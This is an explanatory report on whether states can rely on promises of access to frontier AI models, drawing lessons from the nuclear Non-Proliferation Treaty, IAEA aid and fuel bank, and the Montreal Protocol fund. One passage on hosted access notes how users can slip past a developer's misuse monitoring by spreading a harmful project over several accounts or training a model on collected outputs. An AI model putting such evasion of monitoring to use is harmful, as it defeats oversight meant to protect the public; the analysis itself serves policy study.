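# Promises of access to advanced AI for other states in international agreements

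## What could be shared, and what counts as a promise

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which researchers call frontier models. Nearly every other state depends on what those companies choose to sell or release. Many governments would like a firmer promise of access to the best models for their people, help in building their own, or a share of the profits. Such promises appear in draft treaties, United Nations texts, bilateral deals and company programmes. They differ in what they offer and in how easily the giver can withdraw them, so a state has to consider both before relying on one.

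Very few states can make such a promise. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites South Korea's science ministry, which counts 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. Computing capacity is even more concentrated. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the American share of the world total at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. The United States and China are the leading states, and every other state, however rich, is non-leading.

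Non-leading states want different things. Japan, South Korea and the larger European economies, which analysts call middle powers, have engineers, capital and some computing capacity of their own. They also have something to trade, since American AI companies rely on European lithography machines and Korean memory chips. They fear being cut off or pressured. Brookings, a Washington think tank, advises them to seek a choice of suppliers, bargaining power, and portability, the ability to move their work between suppliers. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, suggests a more direct exchange, in which a middle power offers a frontier company some specialised capability in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power.

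Low-income states are much less prepared to use advanced AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) notes that nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity and more than two-thirds have no dependable internet. More than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so. Guaranteed access to a frontier model is of little use without reliable electricity, so these states have reason to ask for infrastructure and training first. Governments in general have similar priorities. Organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions ahead of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to rank capacity-building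 first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

But poorer states ask for more than aid. At a Security Council session in September 2026, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, objected to developing countries becoming "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and wanted a part in writing the rules, The Straits Times reports in *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

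### Benefit sharing: the options and the motives

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, sorts these demands most carefully. It defines benefit sharing as "efforts to support and accelerate" other countries' access to what AI yields, whether economic gain or some wider good to society. The word "efforts" limits the definition to benefits that somebody sets out to spread and excludes those that spread passively through markets, a distinction that *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) also draws. A company that sells subscriptions in Nairobi at its usual price is therefore not sharing benefits, but a government that pays for a discount there is, even if its real aim is to win customers for its own industry, because the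 definition doesn't require generosity.

Dennis and colleagues identify three things that a giver could share. One is the resources needed to develop AI: computing power (compute), data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Their example is the East African Innovation Lab, which Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned for Nairobi to support local organisations developing AI services. The lab was part of a $1 billion digital initiative for Kenya. Each resource is of limited use without the others, so a country with donated chips but no engineers cannot do much with the chips.

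States could also share access to finished systems. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, a public lender that helps foreign buyers pay for American goods, authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy access to American AI. That is a very small sum for almost four years, and such financing does not make the product free.

The last option is money. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal from 2019, AI companies would commit to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold, which could be a set fraction of world economic output. They have to commit early, while the profits are still hypothetical and the pledge costs them little. OpenAI's original structure was similar. It capped investors' returns and sent anything above the cap to a non-profit. When Dennis and colleagues wrote, the press had already reported that the company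 planned to drop the cap to attract investors. This suggests that companies may back out of such promises when keeping them becomes expensive.

Dennis and colleagues find three motives for sharing, and each tends to lead to a different kind of promise. One is economic growth and better services in poorer countries, which development agencies and many UN bodies want. Money is the most flexible way to support this, because the recipient can spend it on whatever is most lacking, such as power lines. A second is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and without undue outside control. Those who care about this will tend to prefer sharing chips, data and training, which continue to be useful after the donor's support ends.

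The remaining motive is geopolitical. A leading state may share in order to win markets, keep partners away from a rival, or get other states to accept safety rules. Safety rules face a collective action problem because all states may gain from common standards, yet each has some reason to ignore them, particularly if it hopes to build its own AI industry. Conditional access, which lasts only as long as the recipient keeps stated rules, could give states more reason to comply. It might also reduce competition, if a state that trusted the promise decided it had less to lose by not racing. But Dennis and colleagues point to formal models of AI races in which sharing technology can have the opposite effect, by bringing a lagging state close enough to the front that it decides to race.

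These motives conflict over withdrawal. A leading state that shares for leverage wants to be able to stop, because the threat of stopping makes recipients keep the rules. For a recipient that wants independence, the leading state's ability to stop is the main danger. Dennis and colleagues add that a broken promise can leave a country worse off than no promise would have, if the country had planned its services around the promised supply and neglected alternatives.

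### Who can switch it off

A recipient's exposure depends first on the technical form of the access. Dennis and colleagues distinguish applications, APIs and openly published models. A copy of a model hosted in the recipient's own country falls between an API and an openly published model, and needs separate treatment because control over it can be divided.

A public application is a finished product, such as ChatGPT, that anyone with an account can use. The company can block individual users or whole countries. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, North Korea, Iran, Russia, Syria, Venezuela or parts of Ukraine under conflict. Anthropic also excluded Libya and Myanmar from access to its model Claude, while Google offered Gemini in Venezuela. These differences suggest that companies choose at least some of the exclusions themselves. Price also limits access. ChatGPT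 Plus, the paid version, cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which Dennis and colleagues compare with average annual incomes of $1,145 or less in low-income countries.

An API (application programming interface) is a paid connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. A health ministry could use one to build a service for sorting patients. Since the model never leaves those servers, the developer can cut the connection, raise the price or retire the version that the service depends on, and the developer's home government can order it to stop providing access. The developer can also use this control legitimately, to limit what customers do with the model and enforce rules against misuse. But losing an API does more damage than losing an application, because every local product built on the API fails too.

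With a hosted copy, the model's weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour) sit in a data centre on the recipient's soil. Even there, the developer can turn the copy off from abroad if its staff or software must authorise each use. If a local operator holds the weights outright, a foreign order cannot easily stop a copy that is already running, but it can end updates, support and the supply of new chips. Brookings makes a related point about Noetra, a Japanese project that is developing models for robots and industry. The project remains exposed to US jurisdiction because its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia.

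Downloadable weights are the one form of access that nobody can take back, because once a developer has published them, anyone with enough hardware can keep a copy and run the model indefinitely. This protects the recipient, but it worries people concerned with misuse, since a model that turns out to be dangerous is practically impossible to recall. Chatham House warns that middle powers relying on open models such as DeepSeek's or Meta's Llama may still have a dependence problem. For one thing, a developer can decline to publish its next model, and the World Bank finds that the share of newly released notable models that are open has declined steadily since 2020.

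States can also get open-weight models without signing an agreement. The think tank ORF Middle East judges that Chinese ones are already good enough for most business tasks, at a fraction of the price of American proprietary models. If so, a promise of access is valuable only for what it adds to these models. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* expects that even countries with open models may want assured access to frontier systems for a limited set of exceptional capabilities.

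### What makes a promise binding

The technical form of access determines who is able to end it, but not whether they are allowed to. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) provides a useful way to analyse the second question. It describes international commitments by their obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is high when the parties are under a legal duty. Precision is high when the text leaves little doubt about what each party must do. Delegation is high when the parties have given an outside body authority over the agreement, above all to interpret it and settle disputes about compliance.

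Each feature varies in degree, independently of the others. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property has a high degree of all three. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost nothing. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an accord on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise, but its signatories made clear that it was not legally binding.

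Precise wording matters more in international agreements than in domestic law. A national legislature can prohibit "reckless" driving and leave the courts to decide what that means. Most international agreements have no court to interpret them, so a state that makes a vague promise usually decides for itself what it promised.

Suppose a leading state wants to offer public hospitals abroad the use of a frontier model through an API. The quantity is a number of tokens, the small chunks of text in which developers measure and bill for use. These four invented drafts concern the same hospitals:

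| Form | Draft text | Legal duty | Precision | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with a number | "Until 31 December 2031 the supplying state shall ensure that public hospitals in each receiving state can use at least two billion tokens a month of the most capable model on sale in its own market. An arbitral tribunal shall settle disputes, and its decision is final." | Yes | High | The tribunal |
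| Treaty without a number | "The supplying state shall endeavour, with due regard to its security and circumstances, to facilitate the use of advanced AI by public hospitals in receiving states." | Yes, but weak | Low | The supplying state, in practice |
| Summit declaration | "We intend to provide public hospitals in each partner country with two billion tokens a month until the end of 2031. This declaration creates no legal rights or duties." | No | High | Nobody with authority; critics and the press |
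| Company programme | "Eligible hospitals may apply for free credits. We may change or end this programme at any time." | None to continue | Low | The company |

The supply might stop in 2028 because the supplying state's security officials order a halt or, in the company programme, because the company decides to stop. Under the treaty that sets a number, a receiving state can then claim breach before the tribunal. According to Abbott and colleagues, international law requires the state in breach to make reparation, by restoring the supply if possible and otherwise by paying, and allows the injured state to take proportionate measures of its own. The supplying state can plead a defence such as necessity, but it has to argue that defence in legal terms before the tribunal.

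Under the treaty without a number, the receiving state has a legal claim but will struggle to win it, because "endeavour" requires only an attempt and the supplier can cite the phrase about security as its excuse. Such wording is fairly typical. The articles of the International Monetary Fund, for example, oblige members only to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies, with due regard to their circumstances. The summit declaration is far more exact, so everybody can see that the supplier has broken its word, but the only remedies are political. Hospitals on the company programme have lost a service that the company had reserved the right to end.

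A treaty that specifies an amount of access and lets a tribunal settle disputes may still not guarantee that access continues. Most arms control agreements let each party decide for itself whether "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and withdraw if so. If an access treaty had such a clause, a supplying state that felt threatened could lawfully leave, and the tribunal would then have little to decide about future supply.

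Abbott and colleagues define legal force by the features of the rules and leave compliance out of the definition, so that researchers can ask whether legal force produces compliance. In their view, the care that states take over wording suggests that states believe wording makes a difference, which is weaker than evidence that it does.

### Promising what a company owns

The treaty drafts above would bind states, but in the United States and most other places, companies own the models. Abbott and colleagues note that a state must meet its treaty duties even where they conflict with its domestic law. A government could therefore be in breach because a private company declined to serve a foreign hospital. To avoid this, it should promise only access that it can compel, buy or license.

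Compelling means a domestic law that requires companies to supply foreign users on set terms. It would give a treaty the most secure basis, but it looks the hardest politically, because Dennis and colleagues expect companies to resist sharing their most capable systems wherever exclusive access gives them an advantage. Buying is simpler. The government pays the company for access and passes it on, much as donors subsidise vaccines for poorer countries through the global alliance Gavi. The promise then depends on continued funding, and rich states have a poor record with open-ended spending pledges. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid.

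Licensing is a leading state's most direct power. Through export controls, the national rules that restrict transfers of technology abroad, a government decides whether a company may serve foreign customers. It can promise to grant the licences and leave them in place. This costs no public money and compels nobody, but it addresses a risk that no company can remove, which is that the government itself will block access. In 2025 the United States imposed a licence requirement on sales of one Nvidia chip to China and later reversed it, and in June 2026 a US directive led Anthropic to temporarily suspend two of its models for all users.

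A non-leading state can also bypass the other government and sign a contract with the company, as Chatham House proposes. The contract is binding in the ordinary sense, because a court or arbitrator can award damages for breach. But it does not bind the company's home government, and a well-advised company would insist on a clause excusing it if that government ordered it to stop supply. For more assurance, a recipient would need the company to promise supply and the company's home state to promise not to interfere.

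### The gaps that access might narrow

Officials often say that sharing AI will close "the gap" or "the divide" between states. These terms cover at least three differences, and a promise can shrink one without changing the others.

The usage gap is the difference between states in which AI systems their people can run and how much they use them. All four drafts for the hospitals address this gap. Internet connections, devices and prices affect it as much as permission does, so a state can have full legal access to a model that few of its citizens use.

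The development gap is the difference between states in their ability to build advanced AI themselves. That ability depends on compute, engineers and data, none of which come with an API subscription. The World Bank separates three steps for developing countries: adopting existing tools, adapting them to local needs, and advancing the technology by building frontier models and the infrastructure for them. It considers the last step unrealistic for most of these countries in the near future. Adapting falls between using AI and developing it, because a team that retrains an open-weight model for a local language gains some of a developer's skills but remains far from the frontier.

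Diplomats talk less about the assessment gap, the difference between states in their ability to test AI systems and to respond when the systems cause harm. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) describe, with Southeast Asia in mind, regulators who cannot evaluate a frontier model and procurement offices that cannot check one for bias. They want auditors, incident responders, testing tools and evaluations in local languages. The World Bank gives an example of the kind of fault these specialists would look for. In Nigeria, an AI tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned medical norms that suited those countries better than Nigeria.

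## The nuclear treaty that traded access for restraint

Most proposals to offer other states AI in exchange for restraint borrow from the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Its negotiators faced a comparable problem. Five states had nuclear weapons, dozens more wanted nuclear power and nuclear medicine, and much of the same equipment and training could be used for both weapons and civilian purposes.

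The treaty lets members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons and accepts inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, these members receive two promises, one in Article IV about access to peaceful nuclear technology and one in Article VI that all members will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

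*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviewed five security arrangements for lessons about AI and concluded that such agreements use benefit sharing to persuade states to take part. Its case studies cannot show how much the promise of nuclear technology influenced states in 1968. Many signatories had no plans for a bomb anyway, and some that could have built one, such as West Germany and Japan, had American military protection.

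### What Article IV requires of suppliers

The first paragraph of Article IV protects the "inalienable right of all the Parties" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. This helps a state that already has engineers and uranium and wants others not to interfere, but it gives nothing to a state that has neither.

The promise of access is in the second paragraph. Members "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and each has a right to take part. Members "in a position to do so" must also help develop peaceful uses of nuclear energy elsewhere, particularly in states without nuclear weapons, and consider the needs of poorer regions.

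On Abbott and colleagues' scale, this is a legal duty with very low precision and no delegation. The article contains no quantity, price, date or named supplier. A government can argue that it "facilitates" exchange just by letting its companies export, and it decides for itself what is "possible" and whether it is in a position to help. The treaty has no tribunal to overrule these judgments.

The treaty's duties of restraint are much more exact than its promises of access. A state without nuclear weapons had to begin negotiating an inspection agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, or by the day it joined if that was later. The agreement had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. Inspections cover all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. Article III also forbids any member to send nuclear material or specialised equipment to such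 a state unless safeguards apply to the material. A supplier therefore clearly breaks the treaty if it exports without safeguards, but almost never does so by declining to export.

The negotiators wrote a firmer promise in Article V, which covers peaceful nuclear explosions. Engineers then hoped to use these to dig canals and harbours. States with nuclear weapons must make the benefits available without discrimination, at a charge "as low as possible" that excludes the cost of research and development. But interest in these explosions faded, and no state ever received one under the treaty.

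Members still disagree about how far suppliers may attach conditions. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* sets out a reading in which a state can claim benefits only while it meets its non-proliferation obligations, and suppliers must themselves avoid assisting a weapons programme. Under this reading, a supplier with doubts about a customer can present a refusal to supply as compliance with the treaty. The G-77 and China (2026), the developing countries' bloc at the UN, opposed such conditions at the IAEA board's meeting in June 2026, arguing that nuclear security should not be a precondition for technical cooperation projects and that safety concerns should not hamper the transfer of technology.

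### The IAEA's aid programme

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme comes closest to delivering what Article IV promises. It sends experts and equipment to member states and trains their scientists. Its projects include treating cancer with radiotherapy, controlling pests by releasing sterilised insects, and tracing groundwater with isotopes. According to the IAEA, the programme supported 151 countries and territories in 2024, including 36 of the least developed, and health and nutrition made up the largest share of the work. Any IAEA member qualifies, so Pakistan also receives projects, although it has never signed the treaty.

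*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) shows a large difference in how the agency funds inspection and access:

| Purpose | Planned for 2026 | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, mainly inspections | €171.4 million | All members, through compulsory dues |
| Core technical cooperation projects | €92.1 million | Members, mainly through voluntary payments to a fund |
| Additional technical cooperation projects | €35.0 million | Individual donors, when they choose |
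| Recipients' own contribution to projects | €2.0 million | Recipient states |
| Managing the technical cooperation programme | €31.1 million | All members, through compulsory dues |

Each year the agency sets a target for payments to the Technical Cooperation Fund, €98 million for 2026, and suggests a share for each member, but it cannot make anyone pay. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) records that 111 members paid their share in full that year, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. One of the 50 was Spain, whose share was almost €2 million. The fund still received 95 per cent of its target, mostly because the large contributors paid. The United States and China together provided about 41 per cent of the money, so the fund would be seriously short of money if either stopped paying.

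Donations outside the fund vary more from year to year: they were €12.3 million in 2019, €44.1 million in 2020 and €23.5 million in 2021. In 2024 the programme had €135.4 million from all sources, an average of about €900,000 for each country or territory it supported. That is enough to equip a cancer ward or train a regulator, but not to pay for a large power reactor, which costs billions.

Recipients think this breaks the bargain. The G-77 and China call technology transfer the agency's main statutory function and complain that its funding is not "sufficient, assured and predictable". They put payments to the fund in 2025 at 99.6 per cent of the target, while the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, in its statement on the same agenda item, gave 96.6 per cent. Members nearly met the target on either figure, yet the programme's total new resources fell. The high payment rate is weak evidence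 that the funding is adequate, because the members who pay also choose the target. The target for 2027 is again €98 million, with no increase for inflation, and the G-77 and China (2026) had objected in February that this is less than the work needs.

Compulsory dues do not fully solve the funding problem either. In *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (EU, 2026), its statement to the June 2026 meeting, the European Union noted that more than half of the members had not yet paid that year's regular dues, and that the agency's director general expected it could cover operations only until mid-August.

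### Reactors, fuel and the right to refuse

States that want nuclear power have to buy it, usually under an agreement between the buyer's and seller's governments. American law requires such an agreement before companies can export reactors or fuel. The customer must accept inspections, get American consent before enriching or reprocessing the material it buys, and return that material on request if the customer tests a nuclear device. The agreement only permits trade, so the customer must still find a willing seller and pay its price.

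Suppliers can also ask for more restraint than the treaty requires. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both have civilian uses, but they are also the two ways to make material for a bomb. The Emirates then bought four reactors from a South Korean consortium.

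A binding supply agreement can also fail if the supplier's legislature changes the conditions. In 1963 the United States agreed to provide enriched uranium for thirty years for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that barred nuclear exports to states the treaty does not recognize as nuclear-weapon states unless they opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection, which India refused to do. American deliveries ended in the early 1980s, about a decade before the agreement was due to expire, and the reactors kept running because France took over the supply.

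The Indian test also led exporting governments to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They agree on export guidelines by consensus, and each government applies them through its own licensing. The guidelines have no legal force, but they have shaped access more than Article IV has. Since 1992 they have made inspection of all of a customer's nuclear activities a general condition of supply, and since 2011 they have set stricter criteria for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Recipients had no vote on either change, and many see the group as a cartel that rewrote the treaty's bargain after they had signed it. Its members see it as the way to meet their duty not to help weapons programmes.

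The IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank is meant to protect countries that buy reactor fuel from being cut off by suppliers for political reasons. The agency owns 90 tonnes of the uranium, enough to run one large reactor for about three years, and stores it at a plant in Oskemen in eastern Kazakhstan. Donors gave $150 million to set up the bank. A third came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit backed by the investor Warren Buffett, and most of the rest came from governments. The bank received its uranium in 2019.

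A state can buy from the bank if its supply has failed and it cannot find a replacement on the market or from another government. It must also have full inspections in force, have no unresolved questions about its compliance, and pay the market price in advance. The IAEA's director general decides whether a request meets these criteria, so the original supplier has no veto. This is the bank's main advantage over a single state's promise or a national reserve such as the one Russia keeps at Angarsk in Siberia.

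The protection is narrow, though. The uranium is stored as a chemical compound, which a manufacturer has to turn into fuel assemblies that fit the customer's reactor. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China. No state drew on the bank in its first five years. This may be because commercial supply was reliable or because the reserve discouraged suppliers from cutting states off, but the lack of use doesn't show which.

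### India gets the reward from outside

India never joined the treaty, and it tested weapons again in 1998. As a result, its access to foreign reactors and fuel was very limited for three decades. By 2007, a uranium shortage was keeping its nuclear plants well below capacity.

The United States then decided it wanted India as a strategic partner. In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan for civilian nuclear trade, and in September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule requiring full inspections. Several members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, had objected but gave way under American pressure.

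In return, India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection by 2014, to maintain its voluntary halt to nuclear tests and to tighten its export controls. It kept its weapons, and the other eight reactors stayed outside inspection. Supporters of the exemption pointed out that inspectors would see more of India's programme than before, and that isolation had failed to disarm India. Opponents replied that imported fuel for the inspected reactors would free Indian uranium for bombs. They also thought the exemption unfair to states that had given up nuclear weapons in exchange for the access India now received while keeping its own.

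As a result, India bought uranium from several countries, and its plants ran closer to capacity. American companies had expected large sales but built no reactor in India in the following decade, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. Pakistan asked for the same treatment as India and did not get it, but China built two more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an older contract covered them. No member left the treaty in protest.

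The bargain therefore survived the exemption, but a state outside the treaty could now hope to obtain access without giving up nuclear weapons if a leading supplier needed that state enough. However, India waited 34 years after its first test, and few states have its size or strategic value, so the number that could count on the same outcome is limited.

### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

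Sharing nuclear technology was supposed to make weapons less attractive. Several political scientists have tested whether it did the reverse.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann assembled data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. After allowing for other influences such as military threats, he found that states that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a weapon, especially if they also faced threats to their security. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, raised the risk. He argues that civilian projects leave behind people and facilities that make a bomb cheaper and a leader more confident of success. One of his cases is India, whose 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for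 peaceful use.

Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found the danger in a much smaller set of transfers. It studied "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with designing or building a weapon, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants. French aid to Israel and Chinese aid to Pakistan are examples. States that received such help were considerably more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. In a published exchange with Fuhrmann in 2010, Kroenig disputed that ordinary civilian cooperation carried the same risk. Fuhrmann's measure is limited because it relies on agreements, some of which led to few transfers or none.

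In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own aid. They separated projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel) from the rest of the technical cooperation programme. States that received fuel-cycle help were more likely to engage in weapons programmes. This is awkward for the agency because the programme exists to reward states for restraint. But most of the programme's work now concerns health, food and training, so the finding is not a case against the programme as a whole.

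Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) is the most substantial challenge to the pessimists. Miller found that states with nuclear energy programmes between 1954 and 2000 were not significantly more likely than others to seek or build weapons. He accepts that such programmes add technical capacity, but argues that they attract foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect. They also make a state more vulnerable to sanctions, because it depends on foreign fuel and finance. In the mid-1970s, for example, South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France while pursuing a weapons programme. It cancelled the purchase after the United States threatened to withhold financing for a power reactor.

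These studies share a statistical weakness because only about ten states have ever built nuclear weapons. A few cases can change the result, and so can the date chosen for the start of a programme. Causation may also run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to request civilian help. Kroenig's result is the easiest to believe because the mechanism is direct. On ordinary civilian help, Fuhrmann measured agreements and Miller measured energy programmes. Their results are compatible if training and research reactors build capacity while dependence on foreign supply restrains its use. If so, a supplier would do best to sell what the customer must keep buying, and to be wary of transferring skills and equipment that remain useful after the relationship ends.

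### How far AI resembles nuclear technology

Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, which cannot explode like a bomb, while a weapon typically needs about 90 per cent. The gap is smaller than it looks, because well over half of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches reactor grade. But enriching reactor fuel to weapons grade still takes an enrichment plant, which inspectors can look for.

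Inspectors also need to be let in. The IAEA (2026) reported in June that it had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium since the military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites a year earlier. Wasil and colleagues point out that the agency cannot punish a state itself and can only report it to the UN Security Council. Its board referred Iran to the Council in September 2026 for the first time in 20 years, according to Financial News' *IAEA Board Refers Iran to UNSC for the First Time* (2026).

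AI models have no equivalent of uranium's enrichment level. A model that helps a hospital find weaknesses in its network can also help an attacker find them, and one that explains how a virus infects cells may help a vaccine designer or someone planning harm. The difference is the user's purpose, which is hard to tell from the model. Weights can also be copied at almost no cost, and copying leaves the original in place, whereas a tonne of uranium taken from a store is missing from it.

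In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) defends the comparison by applying it to the chips that train models rather than to the models themselves. Frontier training takes enormous data centres that are difficult to hide. Belfield projects that by 2030 the largest training run could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power. The supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Suppliers could therefore make inspection a condition of chip exports, much as they do with nuclear goods.

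This is a good argument about who can build a frontier model. Belfield acknowledges that it would weaken if better algorithms reduced the computing power required or if developers could spread training across many sites. It applies much less to who can use a model, because running a finished model for one customer takes far fewer chips than training it. A count of large data centres would therefore miss a small group using a stolen or downloaded copy for harm.

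With hosted access, meaning use through an API, the developer can look for signs of misuse in the requests and suspend one customer without affecting the others. No nuclear supplier has ever had such control. Canada, for example, could not switch off the research reactor it had supplied to India. Hosted access also resembles the kind of supply that Miller's argument supports, because the customer depends on continued service and acquires little that it could use for other purposes if the service stopped.

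The control has gaps. A careful user can spread a harmful project over several accounts so that each account's requests look innocent, and a competitor can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them. A foreign company also does the monitoring, whereas IAEA inspectors answer to an international body on which recipients have seats. A health ministry may not want its requests read abroad, but protecting its privacy with encryption or a local copy of the model would reduce what the developer could see.

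Monitoring how a state uses a hosted model would also not reveal whether that state is training a dangerous model of its own. If the leading states want restraint in training in return for access, they would still need inspections of chips and data centres, and they would have to decide whether to accept the same inspections themselves. Article III of the NPT requires safeguards only of members without nuclear weapons, so the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states did not have to accept them.

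## The ozone and pandemic treaties that set out who pays and who supplies

Article IV of the nuclear treaty let each supplier decide how much to share. Two later treaties were meant to settle that question in advance. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, rich members pay poorer members' costs of complying through a fund, and a formula determines which costs count. The Pandemic Agreement, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2025, would reserve a share of vaccines, medicines and tests for distribution according to need. The ozone fund has paid for projects since 1991, but states cannot yet sign the Pandemic Agreement.

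### What India and China wanted before they joined

In the 1970s and 1980s scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The original Montreal Protocol required industrialised members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

Developing countries used few CFCs but expected to use many more as households bought their first refrigerators, so the protocol gave them a grace period. *Article 5* of the protocol, published on the UN Environment Programme's website, lets a developing country delay its reductions for ten years if it uses less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year and stays below that level.

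States that refused to join faced trade limits. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, and later had to refuse products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. The original text, printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), made one exception, which let members keep importing from a non-member if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the rules.

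The limits could badly hurt a small country that imported its CFCs. India and China could wait, because they made their own and had enormous home markets. When the treaty's 60 members met in London in June 1990, they accounted for over 90 per cent of world production and consumption. But UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records a warning from the programme's director, Mostafa Tolba, that two of the industrialising nations still outside had more than a third of the world's people. If those two built their industries on CFCs, they could cancel out much of what the members achieved.

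Both countries had indicated in 1989 that they would find it hard to sign without a fund to help them switch to substitutes. India also wanted the technology to make the substitutes itself. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the big chemical companies, backed by Western governments, were reluctant to share it because they feared losing a competitive advantage. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told them to sell the technology or change their patent rights, according to another Los Angeles Times (1990) report. The Hindu recounts that India argued the treaty had to compel the companies to provide the technology, and that industrialised countries saw this demand as "environmental blackmail".

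One developing country's delegate in London pointed out that rich governments wrote laws to stop the transfer of harmful technology but claimed they could not guarantee the transfer of harmless technology. Governments are likewise better able to stop AI companies from transferring technology than to guarantee that they will.

The London meeting created the fund but did not make technology transfer compulsory. India had argued for compulsory transfer but lost after China softened its position. Under the director's draft, UNEP's *Some Language for Consideration by the Parties Regarding Transfer of Technology* (1990), each member would take "every practicable step" to ensure transfer on "fair and most favourable conditions", and the final Article 10A is almost identical. The article creates a legal duty, but one about as vague as the duty in the nuclear treaty. The Indian and Chinese delegates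 still said they would recommend joining, and China became a member in 1991 and India in 1992.

Donors had also made the size of the fund depend on which countries joined. Britain offered at least $9 million for the first three years, rising to $15 million if other major consumers of the chemicals joined. India and China therefore had some evidence that the money would increase if they joined.

### How the ozone fund decides what to pay

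UNEP's *Article 10* gives the rules for the Multilateral Fund. Members agree on a budget for each period, normally three years. Industrialised members split the cost using the United Nations scale of assessments, which is based mainly on national income. Their payments must come on top of other aid. UNEP recorded that in the talks before London one delegation had wanted to use existing World Bank money, so this requirement was a concession.

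The fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning what a country spends under the treaty minus what it would have spent without it. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $2 million of equipment to stop using CFCs, but would have spent $500,000 on replacing old machines anyway. The incremental cost is $1.5 million. If the new equipment also saves $200,000 in electricity, the fund may deduct that and pay $1.3 million. UNEP's rules provide for such savings case by case and require a check for double-counting.

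An executive committee with equal numbers of developing and industrialised countries approves the projects. If members cannot reach consensus, a decision about the fund needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can change the rules alone. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a study of the fund's early work, calls this an "almost revolutionary precedent" in relations between rich and poor countries.

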